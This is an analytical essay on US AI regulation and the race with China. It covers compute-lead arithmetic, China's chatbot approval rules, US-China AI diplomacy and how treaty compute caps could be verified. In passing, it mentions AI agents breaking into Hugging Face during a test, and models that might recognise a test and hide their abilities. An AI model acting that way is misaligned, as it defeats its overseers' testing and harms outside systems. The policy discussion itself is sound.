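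Liability can still delay a release, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test longer. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $500 million in sales but might prevent an accident that would cost it $10 billion. If the month lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point, it saves $100 million on average, and the company will release the model without waiting. If it lowers the chance by ten points, it saves $1 billion, and the company will wait. The delay therefore depends on the danger, which is an advantage over a fixed waiting period. But the company would ignore any harm that the lost month did to national security.

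The incentive created by liability weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it works badly when nobody can predict what courts will decide. Abiri, who wants more regulation, says uncertain liability creates "paralysis".

In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) points out that nobody would tell Americans to stop suing polluters until China cleaned up its own air, because such lawsuits reduce harm at home whatever China does. The comparison works well for harm that American models do to Americans, such as bad medical advice, but less well for a cyberattack that someone could carry out just as easily with a Chinese model.

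### Alexander's calculation

The best-known attempt to add up these costs is by the blogger Scott Alexander, writing in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander considers rules like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, together with tests of whether a model can help cause mass casualties, and reasons as follows:

1. Two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, cost roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so Alexander allows $25 million.
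2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth at most.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that the true burden, including complexity, staff and delay, might be ten times as high, or 1% of training costs. Future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
4. America has about ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2% more, American companies can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

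Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage, R, then a rule that raises training costs by a fraction c uses up this share of it:

share of lead lost = log(1 + c) ÷ log R

With R = 10 and c = 0.02, the share is 0.9%, or three to six days of a one-to-two-year lead, which is Alexander's figure. The table applies the formula to a more recent figure of eight months.

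| Extra cost of training | Compute advantage left | Share of lead lost | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 0.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 4% | 10 |
| 25% | 8 times | 10% | 24 |
| 100% | 5 times | 30% | 73 |

The tenfold advantage in computing power is still a reasonable assumption. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, also estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The cost of training is less certain, because the range of $25 billion to $75 billion was a forecast. If a frontier model costs only $5 billion to train, Alexander's higher figure for testing, $250 million, would add 5%, and American developers would lose about five days.

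Alexander also counts only one model, while companies release several a year. If a developer released six and spent $250 million testing each, the total of $1.5 billion would be 2.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. If three leading developers each spent that much, the total would be 0.7% of the $650 billion that, according to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. With current figures, regulation would still slow American developers by a matter of days.

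These companies may be limited by their supply of top researchers rather than by money, though. They can buy more chips but cannot easily hire a second group of such researchers, so a rule that took up their time could slow development more than one would expect from the cost of complying.

Alexander thinks regulation could do more damage to the businesses that use AI than to those that develop it. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, and to let those people appeal. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb the cost of complying with such rules, but a small company might decide not to use AI at all. Alexander, unlike Ding, thinks China's greatest strength will be putting AI to use.

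Alexander also compares safety rules with chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China would cut America's compute advantage to about two to one. By the formula above, a fall from ten to two would erase 70% of the lead, about 80 times as much as a 2% rise in training costs would. Someone who supports those sales, as Sacks has, cannot consistently oppose a 2% rise on the grounds that it would shrink the lead.

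### Pauses and caps

The calculation doesn't apply to a rule that directly delays development, such as a pause. Companies that can pay a 2% higher bill still can't recover the lost months by spending more.

Alexander replies that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. Pause AI, the most extreme group Alexander discusses, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would sign. But the pause Sanders wants would not depend on China.

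A cap on training compute can also greatly shorten the American lead. If the largest American training run would use ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, then by the same formula, a cap that halved the American run would shorten the lead by 30%, or about 73 days. A cap at the Chinese level would remove the advantage in compute, leaving only any lead that came from better methods.

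A fixed cap also gets stricter over time. A cap set at today's largest run would not reduce the American lead today. But if American companies would otherwise have tripled their compute within a year, the cap would by then have cut that lead by almost half. A legislature that adopted a cap because it seemed harmless would have to keep reviewing it.

Anthropic's filing suggests which measures the company considers burdensome. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. That is an argument against banning recursive self-improvement at only one company, but Hickenlooper's proposed ban would presumably also bind OpenAI and Google, so the remaining risk would be losing to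 Chinese companies.

### Does regulation slow innovation elsewhere?

Some of the best evidence that regulation slows companies comes from Europe. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

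A small developer may give up on an app that earns less than compliance costs, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to give up on its best model for that reason. The study is a good argument for exempting small companies, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely do, but it offers little evidence of how regulation affects large ones.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Firms just below the limit were less likely to innovate, and responded less to new demand, because growing would have subjected them to the laws. The paper estimated, using an economic model fitted to the data, that the laws reduced innovation in France by about 5.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the $500 million threshold in the American laws, so the threshold gives them no reason to limit their growth.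 A start-up approaching $500 million might hesitate to grow, but complying would cost it little compared with training a frontier model.

The EU adopted rules for high-risk AI systems before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. Partly for that reason, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules by up to 16 months. But the EU's transparency duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and American companies have kept releasing stronger ones. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), a statement from the RAISE Act's sponsors, cites those signatures as proof that such duties are feasible. The companies can evidently comply while releasing new models, but nobody knows how fast they would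 have moved without the duties.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that regulation is not the main reason Europe trails America in technology. Bradford blames fragmented markets, a shortage of capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Graylin and Rosenwasser favour regulating AI, but they see Europe's lack of frontier companies as a warning about over-regulation, and say limited venture capital made the problem worse. Comparing Europe with America cannot show how much each cause matters, because Europe has had all these problems at once.

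Others argue that regulation can speed up innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to discoveries that repay some or all of the cost of compliance, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. Abiri relies on this hypothesis and cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb's 2018 meta-analysis of 103 publications found mixed results, but positive effects were more likely for countries or regions than for individual firms.

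These studies give more support to the claim that regulation need not do much harm than to Abiri's claim that it often helps. They also suggest that rules change what companies invent. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* gives two American examples. Safety requirements led carmakers to develop airbags and antilock brakes, and a 1974 law that limited cardholders' liability for fraud pushed payment networks to build early neural networks to detect it. Airbags made cars safer but not faster, and AI rules might similarly produce better methods for controlling models without helping an American company train a stronger one sooner, although customers may prefer a model they can trust.

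Regulators can also let companies test new products under supervision, in a "sandbox". Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in Britain's sandbox for financial technology raised about 15% more capital after joining. That helps a start-up, but Anthropic can already attract investors without a regulator's help.

### Rules that protect the lead

Some safety rules could make it harder for China to catch up. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Precautions that stop a dangerous model from getting out can also protect it from Chinese spies. But disclosure does not ensure good security, because a company could truthfully describe weak defences. A mandatory security standard would provide more protection, but it would also be more expensive.

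Theft is a realistic danger. Lohn (2026), testifying before a congressional commission on China, described hacking as one of several ways the Chinese government acquires American technology. If stealing the best model's weights erased an eight-month lead, a security rule that delayed developers by ten days would, on average, protect as much of the lead as it used up if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about four percentage points. This estimate probably exaggerates the rule's benefit, since a stolen model does not come with the chips and staff needed to build the next one. If the theft erased only half the lead, the rule would have to lower the chance by about eight points.

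Tracking chips to prevent smuggling could help even more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much with it. If those ratios lasted, the formula above implies that stopping the smuggling would lengthen the lead by about half, while Alexander's 2% cost would shorten it by less than 1%. The projection is from 2025, so the exact benefit is doubtful, but the estimated gain is so much larger than the loss that chip tracking would probably still be worthwhile.

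Rules against distillation have a clearer drawback for American companies. Toner (2026) told the Senate that these companies monitor their models for misuse with mixed success and have to balance prevention against easy access for customers. Identity checks that stop Chinese developers also inconvenience honest users. Just Security reports that Anthropic wants rules against distillation but opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models. The Economist expects America's crackdown on distillation and China's shortage of chips to delay Chinese developers by months, "or a year at most". A year would be longer than America's current lead, and even a delay of a few months could make up for a 30-day review.

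A September 2026 analysis went further and argued that regulating American AI would slow China down. An Indian news report summarised it without naming its author, and ChinaTechNews published a version of that summary. The analysis compares the United States to a speedboat towing China, a water skier who has to slow down when the boat does. But a skier keeps gliding towards a slowing boat, and Chinese companies could likewise keep distilling American models until they caught up.

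The comparison fits delays to release better than delays to training. Chinese companies can distil only models they can access, so if the American government takes a month to review a finished model, their distillation has to wait a month too. Meanwhile, the American developer can use the model in its own research.

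## What limits has China accepted, and which would it accept?

China already restricts its AI developers, contrary to a premise of the falling-behind argument. In one respect it is stricter than the United States, because a Chinese company needs the government's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. But Chinese officials designed their rules mainly to control what people read and see, and the rules do much less about the dangers that worry American legislators, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI.

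### How China regulates chatbots

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file details of its algorithms and carry out a security assessment. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

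The April 2023 draft was much stricter. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version requires only effective measures to improve the data, and drops the three-month deadline. The draft also covered research and development, while the final version exempts models that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size, and use it in its own research, without the CAC's permission.

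A technical standard from February 2024 describes what a company has to check:

1. It takes at least 4,000 random samples from its training data. At least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks, which include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy.
2. It puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
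4. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, some of them about Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5%.

Without the last step, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. Officials also test the models. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed on its first attempt without learning exactly why, and that the process took months.

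The government has since added to these rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test or threshold, so developers' obligations under it depend on later regulations. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI companions, aimed at harms such as emotional dependence.

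### Do the rules cover frontier dangers?

The 2024 standard has one sentence on the dangers that dominate the American debate. It tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. The standard gives no test for any of these dangers.

The second version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments that included testing their models before release. Those pledges are also voluntary. By Anthropic's count, few Chinese developers publish safety test results, which suggests that many companies have done little to show they are keeping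 the pledges.

The table compares the Chinese rules with the two American state laws on frontier models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| Duty | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before a public release | Yes, in practice | No |
| Tests for banned political content | Yes | No |
| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Voluntary | Yes, for large developers |
| Duties for models in use only inside the company | None in the 2023 measures | Some, in California |
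| Reports of serious incidents | Within hours, for major cybersecurity incidents | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), for AI safety incidents |

Whether these commitments are comparable depends on the measure, but China's approval process already burdens developers more than either American law does. The United States could adopt SB 53 nationally and still delay its companies' releases less than China does, so it makes little sense to reject such a law on the grounds that China regulates nothing.

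The rules are not comparable in how well they reduce frontier dangers. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, and DeepSeek's model complied with most malicious requests in CAISI's test. A developer can pass an assessment of its chatbot's politics and still release a model that helps people attack computer networks. Publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service to the public, in which case the 2023 measures would not cover the riskiest kind of release.

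The political controls show that Beijing will slow its companies down for something it cares about. It made them wait for approval while ChatGPT was becoming famous. So the claim that China would never accept delays is wrong, although it has not yet accepted much delay for frontier safety.

### Have the rules slowed Chinese companies?

The best-known case is ERNIE Bot, which Baidu unveiled on 16 March 2023 but opened to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the new rules took effect. Until then, only invited testers and business customers could use it.

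Part of the delay came from Baidu, which was still improving the model. Much of the rest arose because there was no settled procedure. Several other companies opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu. Later applicants at least knew what officials wanted.

The CAC says that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. That is about 20 a month, so officials were not keeping most companies out of the market. But the figures do not show how long each company waited or how many gave up.

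Censoring training data and models' answers may slow Chinese developers more than waiting for approval does, because it takes up skilled people, while researchers can work on the next model during the wait. Judging by what Chinese executives complain about, though, a shortage of chips has held China back more than the CAC has.

China's experience is evidence against the claim by Americans that any approval process would be fatal to a country's AI industry. Chinese companies have worked under one for three years, with about a tenth of America's computing power, and are only around eight months behind. They might have been closer without it, but their industry has not collapsed. An American licence that tested for dangerous abilities could take longer than China's, since it is easier to check a chatbot's answers about politics than to find out whether it can help design a virus.

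### Is Beijing racing to build general AI?

China's AI plans mostly concern adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. This language is competitive, but it is about using AI in factories and services rather than building the first superintelligence.

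Other evidence points towards a race. Xi said in 2018 that AI was a strategic means of winning the initiative in global technology competition. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general intelligence, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence.

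Spending suggests that China's AI ambitions are real but its means are limited. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or under $18 billion a year. The four big American technology companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than nine times as much per company.

The two sets of evidence are compatible, because a government can want AI in every factory while its companies try to build much more powerful systems, and money for chips and data centres helps with both. But a state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two companies, and China has let dozens compete. This is weak evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence, because the government could change course quickly or run a project in secret.

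Whether the Chinese state is racing matters a great deal for diplomacy, but less for the falling-behind argument. If Moonshot or DeepSeek caught up during an American pause, the government could use their models whatever its earlier plans had been. In negotiations, a government that mainly wants useful AI would lose little by agreeing to limits on the most extreme systems. But it might also see little point in an agreement if its leaders think those systems are a distant American obsession.

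### The Chinese version of the argument

People in China make the falling-behind argument about the United States. In 2023, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued that the greatest danger to China was failing to develop AI. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that China could not remain a follower forever.

Worries of this kind seem to have influenced Chinese rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules look stricter than they are, because officials want the industry to grow and compete. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but with a higher risk of accidents. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. Disagreement about what the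 law should contain is one of many possible reasons.

The Chinese version of the argument is in some ways stronger than the American one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind has more reason to take risks, because it will probably lose if it is cautious. Chinese officials can also cite Trump's own words and the repeal of Biden's safety order as evidence that the United States will not bind itself.

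An American who finds the argument convincing should therefore expect Chinese officials to as well. In that case, American deregulation is part of the reason China does not adopt frontier limits, and the US deregulates because China has not adopted them.

### From Biden's talks to Trump's

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this "a modest deliverable". The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese statement only listed AI among subjects for cooperation, alongside counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

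A more concrete result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their public accounts. The statement was narrow, since it left both countries free to use AI in other systems, such as those for early warning. It also required little of either country, because neither wanted a computer to launch its missiles. But it bound both sides at once, and neither has renounced it since Biden left office.

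A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned competition over technology. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Four months later there was still no signed agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

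The dialogue began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. One advantage of this was that senior officials were already meeting regularly. It also made it easier for either side to trade AI safety against tariffs or chips.

Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September. That day, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In China's account, however, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. Both accounts could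 be accurate if Xi wanted more talks but was not asking for binding limits.

During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact could make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial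 intelligence".

An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Without a quick explanation, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. But a channel works only if somebody answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

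### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the November round met. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported Bessent as saying that the countries had already launched the dialogue. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither Bessent's reported remarks after the Shenzhen trip nor the Chinese report of the summit mentions a separate session. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

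An exchange of testing methods, if it took place, could make it much easier for the two governments to agree on a limit later, because they could measure dangerous abilities in the same way. It would also carry some risk for the United States, since a good test for cyberattack skills can help a developer train a model in those skills.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. But on AI, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

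Some outlets nevertheless reported a breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traced the phrase to an interview in which Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." Trump added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum.

The official Chinese account does not confirm such an agreement. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump suggested cooperation on agricultural products, energy and superintelligence. Their report does not mention guardrails. At most, the leaders shared a sentiment and left the details for later, so "agreed on minimum guardrails" is too strong.

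The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the two positions because the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

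China and the US could agree to keep a person involved in launching major military operations because neither would lose ground in building better AI models. But the understanding leaves a lot open. "Major" could exclude a single drone strike, and an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is barely involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

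The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the military understanding either. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since governments leave things out of such accounts for many reasons, but it does make the understanding weaker than the one on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing. China has been cautious about military commitments before. In September 2024, it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

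Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, mainly to settle tariffs. If the military understanding is real, they could easily confirm it there in a joint statement.

### What China offers

Xi conceded nothing new when he appealed to keep AI under human control. The same phrase appears in China's October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which also proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared safety standards, cooperation on risk assessment, and more help with AI for developing countries. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

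None of these offers sets limits on how large a model a company may train or which abilities it may release, so no Chinese developer would have to change what it was doing if Trump accepted the Action Plan. The American position also lacks these limits.

Sceptics see the offers as diplomacy rather than arms control. A new organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over technical standards and goodwill in countries that resent American dominance, with little burden on Chinese companies. Sceptics also suspect that China talks of cooperation to get export controls loosened, and they doubt it would keep an important promise. Xi and Barack Obama agreed in 2015 that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 an American intelligence official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

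These are good reasons to want precise, verifiable terms, but weaker reasons not to ask for any. China may be offering vague principles because it wants nothing more, or because Washington has never proposed anything specific. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, similarly told Ng that in Shenzhen, starting with easy subjects such as farm trade "can also build more mutual trust", though he thought AI and chips would be much harder.

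### Which limits would China accept?

China objects most clearly to anything that would keep it permanently behind. In the 2023 initiative, it says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and efforts to obstruct other countries' progress. Chinese officials would object to export controls on these grounds, and probably to many versions of a pause.

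This makes a deal on training hard to reach, because almost any limit that one side finds fair will look like a defeat to the other. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese one uses 10. If both countries freeze at those levels, or both cut by half, the ratio stays at ten to one. Americans would call that a comparable commitment because it slows both sides equally, but Chinese officials would see a treaty that made American superiority permanent. A common cap of 50 units would seem fairer to Chinese officials, but at first it would restrain only American companies. By the earlier formula for the effect of a cap, it would also use up about 30% of the American lead.

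China could ask for chips in return for accepting a freeze. That might be a bad deal for the United States, because large chip sales could shrink its lead more than the safety rules it was trying to protect would.

Limits on conduct avoid the problem because they do not depend on who is ahead. Both countries could agree to report serious incidents, keep people in charge of nuclear launches, or test models before release to see whether they help people make biological weapons. China has its own reasons to want such tests, since a terrorist with a Chinese model could attack Shanghai as easily as New York. Its officials can already hold back a chatbot until it passes a test that includes political questions, and they could add questions about biological weapons.

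An American rule requiring the same tests would then have a real Chinese counterpart. The hardest case would be open weights, which Chinese companies use to win customers abroad and which nobody can recall after release. A promise to withhold the weights of models that fail a dangerous-capability test would hurt Moonshot and DeepSeek far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose best models are closed anyway. Beijing has not offered such a promise and would probably want something substantial in exchange.

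## Could each side check that the other was keeping its word?

That depends on what they promise. The United States and China could probably already spot each other training a very large model at a single site, because that takes an enormous building full of chips. Neither can yet confirm what the other's data centres are computing without seeing their secrets, and they may never be able to check most military uses of AI.

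### Which promises are easiest to check?

Negotiators could choose from four main kinds of promise. From easiest to hardest to check, they are:

1. Neither country trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.
2. Developers test each model for dangerous abilities before they release it. The rival can repeat the tests once the model is out. It is harder to confirm that the developer ran them beforehand, or that the model did not recognise the test and hide what it could do.
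3. Nobody lets AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Inspectors would have to know what the systems were working on.
4. Governments do not use AI for certain purposes, such as choosing military targets without human approval. Inspectors would have to see inside weapons and command systems.

Even the promise to test before release has a serious gap. If Moonshot published a model's weights without testing it, American officials could find out within days, but by then nobody could recall the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also points out that testing public products misses any model that a government uses in secret.

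AI research is hard to police because much of it involves only small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models eventually need far more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

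Military promises are even harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that even five years of serious effort would give countries only a limited ability to check whether rivals were following rules on AI weapons. An army is unlikely to let its rival examine the software in its drones, and it could change the software after the inspectors left. The understanding Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, about keeping people involved in military decisions, would be very difficult to verify.

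China is more likely to accept limits on conduct than limits on training, but limits on conduct tend to be harder to check.

### How visible is a frontier training run?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, but spends much of its time waiting for data and achieves only 40% of that. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the developer needs:

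10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the run would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as roughly 25,000 American homes.

The largest runs of 2026 are much bigger. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model, although many of the newest leading models have no estimate. On the same assumptions, that run would take about 302,000 chips and 300 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures are probably lower. Chips two and a half times as fast would cut the number to about 120,000, still enough to fill a very large data centre.

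Draft treaties set very different limits. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The strictest later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals. The table converts those limits into chips and power, using the assumptions above.

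| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (limit in MIRI's draft) | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations (limit in *Building the Pause Button*) | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations (the example above) | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (GPT-6 Astra, estimated) | 302,000 | 300 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations (limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) | 322,000 | 320 MW |

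The two loosest proposals would allow a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, but only with a licence. MIRI's proposal would cap runs at about a thousandth of that size. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI calls its numbers guesses that need more study.

Stricter limits require more intrusive checks. A country could see a breach of the loosest limits from space, but a training run just over MIRI's limit would fit in an ordinary commercial building, so inspectors would need to know where almost every AI chip in the world is. MIRI's limit is so strict because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model.

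### Finding the chips

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would register each chip when the factory made it, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived in a monitored data centre. The records would show how many chips each country had and where they should be. They would also show who bought which chips, information companies would rather keep private, but would reveal nothing about the AI models. China's own chipmakers would have to let inspectors in too.

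Chips can be moved after they are installed, so inspectors need a way to recheck their location. In a "ping" test, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method reveals neither the chip's exact location nor the data it is processing.

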